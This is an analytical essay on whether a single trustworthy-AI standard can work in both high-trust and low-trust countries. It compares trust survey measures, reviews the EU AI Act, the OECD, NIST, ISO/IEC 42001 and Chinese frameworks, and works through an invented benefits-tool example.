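# Can one standard of trustworthy AI work in both high-trust and low-trust societies?

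## The kinds of trust and how surveys measure them

Trustworthy AI means artificial intelligence that deserves people's reliance because it does what its makers claim, avoids undue harm, and leaves somebody answerable when it fails. A standard for trustworthy AI is a written set of requirements for such systems or the organisations behind them. Governments, standards bodies and companies have produced many of these standards, and a good number of the people writing them hope that one can work everywhere. This is difficult because countries differ widely in how much people trust strangers, officials, companies and machines. About seven in ten Norwegians tell interviewers that most people can be trusted, compared with one in twenty Indonesians.

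Suppose a national regulator tests a medical chatbot against the standard and certifies it as safe. A patient cannot check the chatbot's safety herself, so she has to rely on the regulator and on people she will never meet, including the engineers who supplied the test results, the laboratory that checked them and the officials who signed the certificate. Most patients in one country would accept the certificate and use the chatbot, while many in another would assume that the company had paid for the certificate, even if the standard, the chatbot and the test results were identical in both countries.

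### Trust and trustworthiness

The patient's decision involves several attitudes that researchers treat separately. Her view of the unseen engineers and testers depends partly on generalized trust, the belief that one can trust most people, including strangers. Her view of the regulator reflects institutional trust, which is confidence in bodies such as governments, courts, regulators or companies. *Three forms of trust and their association* (Newton and Zmerli, 2011) distinguishes both general social trust and political trust from particular trust, which people have in those they know. Particular trust is of little help to the patient here unless she knows someone at the laboratory.

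Trust in AI is a person's willingness to rely on AI systems. There is no agreed way to measure it, so a figure for it is informative only together with the survey question or scale behind it. If a foreign regulator certifies an AI system, the person's own government may first have to accept the certificate. That involves trust between states, which is one government's expectation that another will keep its word in matters it cannot fully check. Opinion polls do not measure trust between states, because ministers, diplomats and intelligence services form it, and a government can trust hardly anyone abroad even when its public trusts nearly everybody.

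These attitudes are correlated to some degree. In a 2024 survey of about 1,400 Austrian internet users, generalized trust was the strongest predictor of trust in people met only online, according to *Generalized trust as a foundation for online trust* (2025). But on a scale from 0 to 10, respondents' trust averaged 4.5 for people in general and 2.3 for people they knew only through the internet. So a person's general trust is a fair guide to whether she will trust more than others do in a new setting, but a poor guide to how much she will trust.

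Trustworthiness is the quality of deserving trust, whether or not anyone gives it. The philosopher Onora O'Neill stressed the difference between trust and trustworthiness in her 2002 BBC Reith Lectures and in later work. She argues that the aim should be well-placed trust, not simply to rebuild trust, as politicians and companies often say they want to do. The clients of a fraudulent financier, for example, would have been better off with less trust. Well-placed trust goes to people and institutions that deserve it, in the matters where they deserve it. One might trust a teacher to teach a child to read but not to drive the school bus. In O'Neill's view, those who want trust should therefore first be competent, honest and reliable, and then give others evidence of this that they can judge. Research on automation has a similar idea, calibrated trust, which is trust that matches how reliable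 a system or institution is.

On this view, a patient is right to disbelieve a regulator that sells its certificates, and a campaign to raise her confidence would do harm. Trust surveys measure how many people believe an institution but not whether those people are correct. A low score may therefore reflect prejudice or good judgment, and distinguishing them requires separate evidence about the institution.

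### The survey questions and what they yield

Most international figures on generalized trust come from one survey question, which asks whether, generally speaking, "most people can be trusted" or "you need to be very careful in dealing with people". The German pollster Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann formulated it in 1948, as Lin and Gelfand recount in *Do Conceptualizations and Measures of Trust Reflect a WEIRD Bias?*, and the World Values Survey, a long-running international study of social attitudes, has used it since 1981. A country's score is the share of respondents who choose the trusting answer. The score also depends on small choices in how the data are processed. Our World in Data's *Agree "Most people can be trusted"* (2025), which merges the World Values Survey with its European sister study, includes "don't know" and "no answer" in the total, which lowers the score where many people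 decline to choose. It also labels all interviews from 2017 to 2022 as "2022".

To measure trust in institutions, interviewers name several organisations and ask how much confidence the respondent has in each: a great deal, quite a lot, not very much or none at all. Analysts usually add together the shares of respondents who gave the top two answers.

The latest wave with results for many countries is the seventh, from 2017 to 2022. An eighth began in January 2024 and should run through 2026, according to the Center for Political Studies' *World Values Survey*, and only scattered national results have appeared. King's College London compared 24 countries from the seventh wave in two reports, *The state of social trust* (2023) and *Trust in trouble?* (2023). Eleven of them, in percentages of adults, give a fair idea of the range:

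| Country (interviews) | Say most people can be trusted | Trust people they meet for the first time | Have confidence in the government | Have confidence in the courts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norway (2018) | 72 | 68 | 59 | 86 |
| China (2018) | 64 | 13 | 95 | 86 |
| Sweden (2017–18) | 63 | 74 | 51 | 76 |
| United Kingdom (2022) | 46 | 52 | 24 | 65 |
| United States (2017) | 37 | 40 | 34 | 58 |
| Japan (2019) | 34 | 11 | 40 | 78 |
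| South Korea (2017–18) | 33 | 18 | 51 | 62 |
| Greece (2017) | 8 | 10 | 13 | 60 |
| Brazil (2018) | 7 | 23 | 23 | 50 |
| Indonesia (2018) | 5 | 9 | 79 | 72 |
| Philippines (2019) | 5 | 27 | 82 | 78 |

Countries don't fall on a single scale from low trust to high, which makes the phrase "low-trust society" ambiguous. Norway and Sweden score well on trust in both strangers and government, and Greece and Brazil score badly on both. But Indonesia and the Philippines tie for last among all 24 countries on trust in most people, while only China ranks above them on confidence in government. Britain is sixth for trust in most people but in the bottom third for confidence in government. Across the 23 countries with both figures (Egypt has none for government), the correlation between the two is about 0.2, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Without China, it falls to 0.03.

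Confidence in the government is also a poor measure of confidence in the state as a whole. Only 13% of Greeks had confidence in their government and 7% in political parties, but 60% had confidence in the courts and 43% in the civil service. In the United States, the figures were 15% for Congress and 58% for the courts. It matters, then, whether people associate an AI regulator with judges, civil servants, or the ministers who appointed its head.

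Scores for governments also change quickly because many respondents are probably judging whoever is in office, as King's College London cautions. Confidence in the German government rose from 23% in 2006 to 44% in 2018. *World Values Survey* (2026), published by the research organisation diaNEOsis, gives the first Greek results from the survey's eighth wave. Confidence in the government was 15 points above its 2017 level, while confidence in the courts and the public administration fell. Generalized trust rose slightly over the same years, to 14%. In Mexico, 17% had confidence in the government in 2018. By late 2025, two presidents later, Mexico was one of only eight countries where the OECD's *Drivers of trust over time* (2026) found that a majority had at least moderately high trust in the national government. Part of that increase may come from differences in method, since the OECD uses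 a 0-to-10 scale and its Mexican sample covers only city dwellers. On average across the OECD's members, which are mostly wealthy democracies, 40% trusted their government and 43% did not.

The wording of a trust question can change a country's score more than the passage of years does. Pew Research Center, in *Where most people trust others and where they don't around the world* (2025), asked people in 25 countries whether most people can be trusted or most people can't. The share choosing "can" was 83% in Sweden, 55% in the United States and 53% in Indonesia, which scored 5% in the World Values Survey. The likely reason for the gap is the second answer, which in the World Values Survey is "you need to be very careful". A woman who thinks well of her fellow citizens and locks her door at night can agree with that, but would not agree that most people can't be trusted. The Filipino figures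 in the table fit this explanation, since five times as many people trust someone they have just met, completely or somewhat, as say that most people can be trusted. Wording can't explain everything, though, because Pew's Indonesian score rose from 41% to 53% in a single year.

Poll results also depend on who takes part. In Pew's face-to-face interviews, most Indians said that most people can't be trusted. In Ipsos' *30% of adults say most people can be trusted*, an online poll in 30 countries, India tied with China for first place at 56%. The two results need not contradict each other, because an online panel in India probably leans towards people with more schooling and money, and Ipsos found that people with degrees were more trusting. Still, someone could cite a reputable pollster to label India either high-trust or low-trust.

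### Whom people picture as "most people"

A Swede and a South Korean can give the same answer when asked whether most people can be trusted, yet have quite different people in mind. Sociologists call this the radius problem, the radius being the width of the circle of people a respondent imagines. *How General Is Trust in "Most People"?* (Delhey, Newton and Welzel, 2011) estimates the radius from newer World Values Survey items that ask about trust in one group at a time. Some groups are close, such as family and neighbours, and others are distant, such as people of another religion or nationality, or people one meets for the first time. For each country, the paper examines which of these answers go along with the answer about most people. The radius is wide if those who trust foreigners and new acquaintances are also the ones who say that most people can be trusted, and narrow if that answer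 follows trust in family and neighbours.

The old question held up fairly well, since "most people" chiefly meant outsiders in 41 of 51 countries. But the radius of trust varied a good deal, and it was wider in wealthy countries and narrower in Confucian ones. Adjusting for it changed some rankings sharply. South Korea dropped 18 places and Thailand 17, according to the blog Marginal Revolution's *How far does the radius of trust extend?* (2014), which also lists China and Romania among the countries that moved most, and Argentina, Poland and Slovenia as the biggest gainers. Welzel's explanation, in The Local's *Survey* (2011), was that South Koreans, Thais and Chinese trust familiar people but not strangers.

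This matters most for China, which ranks second of 24 countries on the question about most people, ahead of Sweden. But only 13% of Chinese respondents say they trust people they meet for the first time, against 74% of Swedes. In China, 17% trust people of another nationality and 88% trust people they know personally. King's College London used such items to score countries on "bonding" trust, which is trust inside one's own circle, and "bridging" trust, which is trust across groups. China, South Korea, Egypt and Iran score high on bonding trust and low on bridging trust. Brazil and Mexico score low on both, and only 43% of Mexicans trust even the people they know personally.

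A country might be called a low-trust society for at least two different reasons. Its people may rely heavily on those they know and be wary of others, or they may be wary of nearly everyone. An acquaintance's recommendation could plausibly help an AI product in Seoul and do much less for it in Mexico City. How far trust extends also matters for certificates that cross borders, because foreigners will have done the testing. Trust in people of another nationality is 91% in Sweden, 84% in Britain and 16% in Japan. These figures are only a hint, because a Japanese patient may be wary of foreigners in the street but content with a foreign laboratory.

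Van Hoorn (2015), in *Individualist–Collectivist Culture and Trust Radius*, treats the level of trust and its radius as two separate quantities, using data on up to 44,845 people in 36 countries. This seems sensible, because a single percentage combines the two, and nobody can separate them using the percentage alone.

### A Western yardstick?

Lin and Gelfand have a more radical complaint. They think that the survey question, and the laboratory games that researchers use alongside it, capture one way of trusting, which is typical of Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic (WEIRD) countries. This generalized trust is impersonal because it isn't directed at any particular person. It is unconditional because it rests on people's good character, regardless of whether anyone would punish a cheat. And it is a default, which a person keeps until somebody disappoints her.

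The usual trust game has the same features. An experimenter gives one player some money, the player sends any part of it to an anonymous stranger, the experimenter multiplies that sum, and the stranger decides how much to send back. Researchers treat the amount the first player sends as the measure of trust. A shopkeeper who would lend her savings to a supplier her family has dealt with for forty years, but sends nothing to an anonymous stranger, is counted as distrustful. Lin and Gelfand draw here on the psychologist Toshio Yamagishi, who compared Americans with Japanese. On Yamagishi's account, people in closely knit societies handle uncertainty through committed relationships that assure cooperation, so they need less general faith in human nature.

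Lin and Gelfand tested for bias by correlating five trust datasets with features of the WEIRD world. The datasets, each covering 35 to 100 countries, were the World Values Survey question, two other sets of survey items, and two collections of experimental games. On average across the five, trust correlated weakly with cultural similarity to the United States (0.16) and more strongly with the quality of a country's institutions and with individualism (0.37 each). The link with education was too weak to distinguish from chance.

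Correlations like these cannot show whether the measure is biased, because a fair measure would produce them too if honest courts and clean government make it safer to trust strangers. Lin and Gelfand cite an experiment consistent with that explanation, in which participants who had dealt with a corruption-deterring institution afterwards trusted strangers with more money. To show bias, researchers would need a good measure of relational trust and evidence that people in supposedly low-trust countries have as much of it as Americans do. Lin and Gelfand call for such measures but do not yet have them. The figures on trust in people one knows personally are a rough substitute, and they are mixed. Egypt (89%) and China (88%) are close to the United States (90%), as one would expect if the critique were right, but Indonesia (51%) and Mexico (43%) are far below.

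The results are a strong reason not to rely on one measure of trust. Answers to the World Values Survey question have a correlation of 0.70 with institutional quality, while cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by letting the other down, has a correlation of 0.14. The two datasets cover different sets of countries, which may explain some of the gap. Even so, the link between good institutions and high trust could look strong or barely visible depending on which measure researchers use.

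### Guarded answers

The measures so far assume that people say what they think. In China 95% of respondents professed confidence in the government, but people in a one-party state may have good reasons to say so whatever they believe. Political scientists try to get around this with list experiments, which divide respondents at random into two groups. One group sees a short list of harmless statements, and the other sees the same list plus a sensitive statement, such as one supporting the ruling party. Respondents report only how many statements they agree with, so the interviewer can't tell what any one person thinks of the sensitive one. Because the groups are alike on average, the difference between their average counts estimates the share who agree with the sensitive statement. If the averages are 1.8 and 2.4, the estimate is 60%.

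Carter, Carter and Schick, in *Do Chinese Citizens Conceal Opposition to the CCP in Surveys?*, used list experiments in two surveys in China. Over 90% of respondents supported the Chinese Communist Party when asked directly, but support fell to between 50% and 70% in the list experiments, and the researchers consider even this an upper bound. Nicholson and Huang (2022), in *Making the List*, repeated earlier list experiments and also found that people overstated their trust in the central government, though a majority still trusted it. The two papers differ more in emphasis than in numbers. Direct questions exaggerate support, but the corrected levels would be considered healthy in most democracies.

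It is harder to say how much of the exaggeration comes from fear. *In Search of Self-Censorship* (2020) approaches the problem by comparing how often people answer "don't know" or give no answer to questions about the regime and to questions about harmless political topics. It also mentions experiments in which Chinese respondents did not give more politically correct answers after hearing that the survey had links to the Party. This is evidence against the simplest explanation based on fear, but respondents who already assumed the Party would see their answers would have had no reason to change them.

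China's 95% measures confidence in the government and the 60% measures support for the Party, so one can't simply replace the other. If guardedness inflates the government figure about as much, China would be near Norway's 59% and still well above Britain. No single discount applies to all authoritarian states. In Russia, a list experiment put support for Vladimir Putin at roughly 80%, compared with 87% from direct questions. Guardedness should distort answers about trust in strangers much less, since few people get into trouble for saying whether they trust other people.

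Whether a country counts as "low-trust" depends on the measure. For example, an AI standard might require extra public evidence with every certificate in low-trust countries. If it used the World Values Survey question about whether most people can be trusted, Indonesia and the Philippines would be the first to qualify. If it used trust in people one has just met, the first would be Japan, Indonesia and Greece. If it used confidence in government, Greece, Mexico and Morocco would qualify first, followed closely by Britain, while Indonesia and the Philippines would not qualify.

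## What a trustworthy AI standard requires and what it takes on trust

A standard for trustworthy AI can have up to four layers. The first is a requirement, for example that a system must be accurate enough for its purpose. The second is evidence that the system meets the requirement, usually test results and documents on how the developers built it. The third is the body that judges the evidence, and the fourth is the signal that reaches the public, such as a certificate, a mark on the product or a published report.

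The requirement for a smoke alarm is easy to state, any laboratory can repeat the test, and a buyer can check the alarm with burnt toast. A standard for trustworthy AI is harder to apply and check. Words such as "fair" and "accurate enough" leave a lot to the judgment of whoever applies them, and a woman whose job application an AI system rejects can't tell from one rejection whether the system is biased.

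Someone relying on a trustworthy AI standard depends on the people who drafted its requirements, who may have written them to suit their employers. The evidence depends on the developers, because they usually choose the test data and run the tests. The assessor has to be competent and free to refuse approval, and somebody has to supervise the assessor. A signal that a system meets the standard works only if people know what it means and believe that a company would be penalised for faking it. Most of this is trust in institutions, including a standards organisation, a company, a regulator and the courts, and people may trust some of these and not others.

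### From ethics guidelines to EU law

In April 2019 a group of 52 experts appointed by the European Commission published the Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI. They wanted AI to be lawful, ethical and robust, and listed seven requirements: human oversight, technical robustness and safety, privacy, transparency, fairness, social and environmental well-being, and accountability. Organisations could assess themselves with a checklist, but nobody reviewed their answers and there was no certification mark.

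According to *Keep Trusting*, a philosophical defence of the idea of trustworthy AI, the guidelines inspired the Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act. The Act entered into force in August 2024. Apart from outright bans, its strictest duties for AI systems apply to "high-risk" ones, which fall into two groups. Annex III lists sensitive uses, such as hiring, border control and public benefits, and Annex I lists existing product laws, such as those on medical devices. The "provider", the company that makes a high-risk system, must manage risks, use suitable data, keep technical documentation and logs, and give instructions to "deployers", the organisations that use the system. It must also make human oversight possible and reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy and security. These duties reflect most of the 2019 requirements, but the Act leaves environmental well-being largely to voluntary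 codes.

Providers do not have to meet these duties yet. The duties were due to start in August 2026 for the uses in Annex III and in August 2027 for products. An amending law, whose text appears in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively. Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their makers change the design significantly, although those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Legislators explained in the preamble to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in the Official Journal of the European Union, that the technical standards and the national arrangements for supervision and assessment were late.

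Those standards matter because the Act's wording is broad. Two private organisations, CEN and CENELEC, write the details at the Commission's request. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission then reviews each standard and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. From that point, a provider that follows the standard has a "presumption of conformity", meaning authorities start by assuming that it meets the part of the law the standard covers.

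The first such standard, EN 18286, came out in July 2026, and CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) presents it as a clearer route to showing compliance. It took legal effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026). EN 18286 covers only quality management, the procedures a company uses to control design, documentation and changes, so a company could follow it and still build an inaccurate system. Portail Qualité's *Fiche technique AI Act standards*, an overview from Luxembourg, lists the standards on risk management and on a "trustworthiness framework" as still under development.

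The public has to trust a drafting committee whose members it largely can't identify. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, asked the European Commission for the experts' affiliations in May 2025, and in July it complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. The Commission told the Ombudsman that it didn't have the affiliations, because the committee's internal platform shows only which national standards body appointed each expert. It added that, according to the committee's own questionnaire, civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half of the members. Corporate Europe Observatory thinks big technology companies dominate, and outsiders can't settle the matter without the names.

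This matters because the drafters' work is not purely technical. They also make discretionary choices about how high-risk AI should protect fundamental rights, as the European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman opens inquiry concerning the development of EU standards for artificial intelligence* pointed out. To speed up the process, CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) allowed AI standards to skip the final formal vote after a successful consultation, with the comments held over to the next edition. The Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration by the Commission, according to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*. However, a sceptical citizen still can't find out whom the drafters work for.

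### Self-assessment and outside assessment

Conformity assessment is the procedure for deciding whether a product or organisation meets a standard. EU law has two main kinds. Under "internal control", the provider assesses itself, following the steps in the Future of Life Institute's *Annex VI*. It checks that its quality management system meets the Act, examines its own technical documentation, and confirms that it designed and developed the AI system as documented. Under third-party assessment, the provider pays a notified body, an outside organisation that a national authority has designated for the task, to do the checking.

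Under the European Commission's *Article 43*, the kind of assessment required depends on the use. Providers of systems for employment, education, policing, public benefits and most other uses in Annex III must follow internal control. For biometric systems, such as face recognition, a provider may choose internal control only if it has fully applied harmonised standards or substitute specifications from the Commission. Otherwise it must go to a notified body, which is an outside assessor. A missing standard can therefore force a face-recognition company to use an outside assessor, but it makes no difference to the maker of a benefits tool. For products, existing product law determines the procedure, and the 2026 amendments make clear that adding AI to a product does not by itself oblige the manufacturer to hire an outside assessor.

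Self-assessment resembles an income tax return. The taxpayer fills it in, the state checks some returns later, and the prospect of a penalty keeps most people reasonably honest. For AI systems, national market surveillance authorities do the checking, and they can demand documents, investigate and take a system off the market. Self-assessment works if companies expect inspections and the inspectors are honest. The Commission may move other Annex III uses to outside assessment, but it must first consider how well internal control works and whether there are enough notified bodies. This suggests that self-assessment is partly a response to a shortage of assessors.

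Outside assessment does not remove the need for trust either. The suspicious patient in the earlier example assumed that the company had paid for its certificate, and she would often be right. But she needs to know whether the assessor could have refused the certificate and kept its other clients, which depends on the authority that supervises the assessor. Which assessors people believe is a separate, empirical question.

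### The OECD, ISO, American and Chinese texts

The OECD adopted its AI Principles in 2019 and updated them in 2024 (OECD, *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in the public sector*, 2026). They call for inclusive growth, respect for human rights and democratic values, transparency, robustness and accountability. They are a recommendation to governments and consist almost entirely of the first layer, so a government can endorse them without anyone testing an AI system.

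The AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in January 2023, covers much the same qualities but puts more emphasis on evidence. Organisations use it to govern, map, measure and manage their AI risks. They decide how much risk to tolerate, and NIST doesn't certify anyone. In July 2025 the White House called for a revision that would drop references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion, so even what "trustworthy" covers can change with a government.

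ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is an international standard for managing AI inside an organisation. A company can hire a certification body to audit it, which gives the standard a real third and fourth layer. But the certificate covers the company's procedures, and a customer may easily mistake it for proof that a particular system is safe. The Commission concluded that compliance with ISO/IEC 42001 could not satisfy the AI Act's article on quality management, because the two differ fundamentally on what "risk" means and what the management system is for. ISO defines risk, roughly, as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, which would include the risk of a lawsuit, while the Act defines it as the probability and severity of harm. ISO/IEC 42001 does require companies to consider effects on individuals and society, but it leaves them much more freedom than the Act does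 over how to address those effects.

China's national standards committee on cybersecurity issued the AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2024 and a second version a year later. The framework classifies risks that arise from the technology and from its use, and recommends countermeasures for each. The second version gives more weight to the danger that humans lose control of AI. The framework is guidance, but separate binding rules apply to some services. A company that offers the public a generative AI service able to influence opinion must carry out a security assessment and file it with the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator. The service then displays a filing number.

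| Text | Evidence | Who judges it | What the public sees | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU expert group's guidelines | Voluntary checklist | The organisation itself | Nothing specific | Not binding |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Technical documentation, tests, logs | The provider for most Annex III uses; a notified body for some biometrics and many products | CE mark, declaration, entry in an EU database for most Annex III uses | Law, with duties from December 2027 and August 2028 |
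| OECD AI Principles | None specified | Nobody | Nothing specific | Non-binding recommendation |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Records of management procedures | The organisation, or a certification body it hires | Certificate for the organisation | Voluntary |
| NIST framework | The organisation's own measurements | The organisation itself | Whatever the organisation publishes | Voluntary |
| China's framework | Recommended tests and safeguards | The organisation; the regulator for some public services | Filing number for those services | Guidance, alongside binding filing rules |

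All six texts call for attention to security, human control and some form of accountability, and none sets a numerical limit on how often a system may make mistakes. This agreement is real but unsurprising, since hardly any government or company favours insecure or uncontrollable AI. The texts disagree more about whom AI should be safe for. The EU and OECD texts start from individual rights, including rights against the state. China's framework gives much more weight to national security and social stability, and China's binding rules treat some political speech as a hazard that a service must prevent. A chatbot that readily criticised the government could pass in the EU and fail in China. More evidence or a more trusted assessor would not resolve this, because the requirements themselves differ.

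### Trustworthy, or acceptably risky?

After reviewing research on institutional trust and AI in the public sector, Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2024) argue in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act* that the Act equates the trustworthiness of AI with the acceptability of its risks. They consider this a simplistic idea of trust and think the EU is overselling what its regulation can achieve.

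Judging an AI system's risk acceptable is different from judging the system trustworthy. Experts might decide that a benefits tool which wrongly delays 4% of applications poses an acceptable risk. An applicant who accepts the figure may still wonder whether the agency wants to help her, whether it would admit a mistake, and why other people got to decide which risk was acceptable for her. She can't answer these questions from an error rate. In their 2022 working paper, Laux and colleagues also warn that people's actual trust may not match the trustworthiness of the AI in use. People could rely on a poor system because it carries official approval, or refuse a good one. According to The Regulatory Review's *Is the Artificial Intelligence Act Trustworthy?* (2023), Laux and colleagues want regulators to take a more participatory approach.

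*Beyond Trustworthy AI* observes that the Act sets no explicit goal for human trust, whether between people or in institutions. Defenders of the Act can use O'Neill's distinction to argue that this is a virtue, since a law should try to make AI deserve trust and leave people free to judge for themselves. But the Act's first article aims to promote the "uptake" of trustworthy AI, which requires people to rely on it.

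A better reply is that an assessor needs something to check. *Keep Trusting* acknowledges that there is still no consensus on what makes an AI system trustworthy. Engineers and lawyers, however, have some experience of gathering evidence about harm. The Act also goes beyond error rates by requiring human oversight and letting people complain to an authority. This seems a good defence of the Act's duties, but a weaker one of the label "trustworthy". Someone who sees that label on a benefits tool may reasonably think it covers the motives of the agency using the tool, which nobody has assessed. This gap also matters for a common standard, because countries could agree on the same limit for wrongly delayed applications but can't agree to have equally honest welfare agencies.

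### An invented example: one benefits tool in two countries

Halvia and Corvenia are imaginary EU members. Most Halvians trust their civil service, compared with one in five Corvenians. Both countries' welfare agencies buy the same AI tool from the same company. It checks sickness benefit applications against other records and flags suspicious applications for a case handler to investigate. The tool and its figures are also invented, but the legal rules are real. The example assumes that the high-risk duties already apply.

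The tool counts as high-risk. The European Commission's *Essential Services* describes a nearly identical case and explains that flagging can lead to delay, suspension or refusal. People who apply for such benefits typically depend on them and are vulnerable in relation to the authorities, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Recital 58*. A tool that only summarised medical reports for a case handler, who then checked the relevant information, would be exempt. The provider classifies the tool itself, at least at first, so others have to trust it not to describe a fraud detector as a summariser.

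In both countries, the tool must be appropriately accurate and a human must be able to overrule it. No rule sets how many honest applicants the tool may flag. It flags 6,000 of the 100,000 applications it checks each year, and 2,000 of those contain real irregularities. The other 4,000 are from honest people, who wait several extra weeks for their money. Halvians will probably assume that officials thought about this trade-off. Many Corvenians will suspect that the ministry likes the delay because it saves money. The standard can't show which group is right, because it lets the company and its customer decide how many honest applicants to flag.

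In a test on 10,000 past cases from each agency, the tool agreed with the investigators' earlier decisions 94% of the time in both countries. Halvian investigators recorded their reasons, and applicants could appeal to a court. Corvenian investigators spent years targeting one poor region, where few people could afford to appeal. So the score is decent evidence of accuracy in Halvia, but in Corvenia it shows mainly that the tool has learned the investigators' habits. Corvenians are right to distrust the result, and a clearer explanation of the 94% would only mislead them further. To meet the same requirement, the company would need a fresh sample of Corvenian cases reviewed by people outside the agency.

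The company judges this evidence itself, because benefits tools fall under internal control. Supervision comes afterwards and relies partly on complaints. If Corvenians think that complaining is useless or dangerous, their regulator will receive few complaints and may conclude that the tool works well. Under the 2026 amendments, an equality body that wants to see the documents must go through the same regulator. Each member state also decides how far authorities may fine public bodies, so Corvenia could spare its own agency from fines. It might help if the company also developed the general-purpose AI model behind the tool, because the Commission's AI Office in Brussels would then supervise the company in place of the national regulator. The Corvenian regulator would still supervise the agency's conduct as deployer.

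The signal is a CE mark, a signed declaration and an entry in an EU database. If a notified body had assessed the system, its identification number would follow the CE mark, but few applicants would notice that the number is missing. They see a letter saying that the agency used AI and that their payment will be late. A Halvian may be unconcerned, while a Corvenian may take the letter as an accusation and withdraw an honest claim. People in either country are unlikely to start with much enthusiasm. In a 2024 survey reported by the OECD, 44% of respondents were confident that AI would assess benefits applications only when this was safe and trustworthy.

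People in Halvia trust the civil service, so they may be slow to notice when it is wrong. In the Netherlands, which scores well on most measures of trust, the tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, partly by using a risk-scoring system that treated foreign nationality as a warning sign. The country's highest administrative court backed the authority's harsh approach for years before changing course in 2019.

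## Whether people in high-trust countries trust AI more

Corvenians, who distrust their civil service, might also distrust the AI it uses, as the benefits tool example assumed. Or they might decide that a machine is at least less likely than an official to require a bribe. Researchers have a hypothesis for each reaction. Under trust transfer, people who trust institutions extend that trust to the AI those institutions use or regulate. Under substitution, people who distrust other people or institutions prefer AI as a replacement.

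Which view is right matters for a common standard. If trust transfers, a certificate will persuade people least in countries where they distrust its issuer. If people treat AI as a substitute, low-trust societies may adopt it readily with or without a certificate, and the greater danger there is that people rely on untrustworthy systems.

### What each hypothesis predicts

Trust transfer means judging something by how much you trust the institution behind it. A patient who can't check a medical chatbot herself, for example, probably has an opinion of the health ministry that recommends it, and she relies on that instead. If people think this way, those who trust institutions should be more willing to rely on AI than people in the same country who don't. Other things being equal, trust in AI should also be higher in countries where more people trust institutions. The effect should be strongest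 for AI that an institution visibly runs or supervises, and weak for an app from an unknown company.

The substitution hypothesis holds that people compare an AI with the person who would otherwise do the job. A driver who expects police officers to invent offences may prefer a speed camera without thinking that cameras are perfect. Distrustful people should therefore favour AI more than trusting people do, particularly where a human has both discretion and a reason to abuse it. The hypothesis hardly applies to translation software, since few people worry that translators are corrupt. There is some direct evidence from online content moderation, where Molina and Sundar (2024) found that distrust in humans can go with more trust in AI. *Conditional Values* (Flanders and Nungsari, 2026) cites that result and warns against assuming that it extends to governments or courts.

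Both hypotheses can be true of the same person because they can concern different kinds of trust. Indonesians, for example, tend to be wary of strangers but confident in their government, so an Indonesian could prefer a machine to a stranger and also trust the machine because the government approves of it. Any test therefore has to specify whom people trust and what sort of AI the survey asked about.

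### The Melbourne/KPMG survey

Researchers comparing trust in AI across countries most often use a survey by the University of Melbourne and the accounting and consulting firm KPMG. Between November 2024 and January 2025, 48,340 adults in 47 countries answered it online. It measures trust with seven questions about how willing people are to rely on what an AI system tells them, to share information about themselves with it, and simply to trust it.

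*Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) reports that 46% of respondents were willing to trust AI systems, with 39% willing in advanced economies and 57% in emerging ones. China, India, Nigeria, Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates were the most consistently favourable emerging economies. Israel, Norway, Singapore, Switzerland and Latvia were favourable by the standards of advanced economies.

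People in emerging economies tend to view AI more favourably than people in rich ones. Since many high-trust societies are rich, this seems to count against the idea that trust in other people carries over to AI. But the countries that favour AI vary in how much their people trust each other. China and Norway, where unusually many people say that most people can be trusted, are both fairly positive about AI. Egypt and Saudi Arabia are positive too, though neither is known for high trust in strangers. Gillespie and colleagues suggest an explanation unrelated to trust, that people in emerging economies have more to gain from AI because it could speed up economic progress and improve their lives.

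The survey's statistical model is better evidence for trust transfer. In this structural model, the researchers specified in advance which attitudes might influence which others, then estimated all the links together. *Uneven Use, Similar Trust?* (Lucau, George-Voicu and Christensen, 2026) reports that the strongest driver of trust in AI was confidence in AI governance, which combines confidence in the organisations that develop AI with the belief that current rules are adequate. Confidence in governance had a coefficient of 0.62, compared with 0.23 for expecting benefits from AI, 0.11 for knowledge and training, and −0.08 for concern about risks.

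This doesn't show that general trust in institutions carries over to AI. Believing that AI companies are competent and AI laws sufficient is close to trusting AI, so a strong link is unsurprising. Causation could also run the other way, if people who have had good experiences with a chatbot conclude that the rules must be working. And because the model pools all 47 countries, we can't tell from its coefficient whether confidence in governance matters as much in Denmark as in Nigeria.

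Other surveys show a similar pattern between regions. Southeast Asian countries are consistently the most optimistic about AI and the most likely to trust their own governments to regulate it, according to Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion* (2026), a review of surveys from more than 30 countries. North America and Europe are more sceptical on both counts. Trust transfer predicts this pattern if the relevant trust is in the regulator rather than in strangers.

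### Who answers an online survey about AI

Some of the gap between emerging and advanced economies may come from who was surveyed. The Melbourne/KPMG survey used online panels of about 1,000 people per country. Such panels miss relatively few kinds of people in rich countries. In emerging economies, Lucau and colleagues note from the survey's own documentation, they over-represent people who are young, urban and university-educated. These people are more likely than average to use and trust AI.

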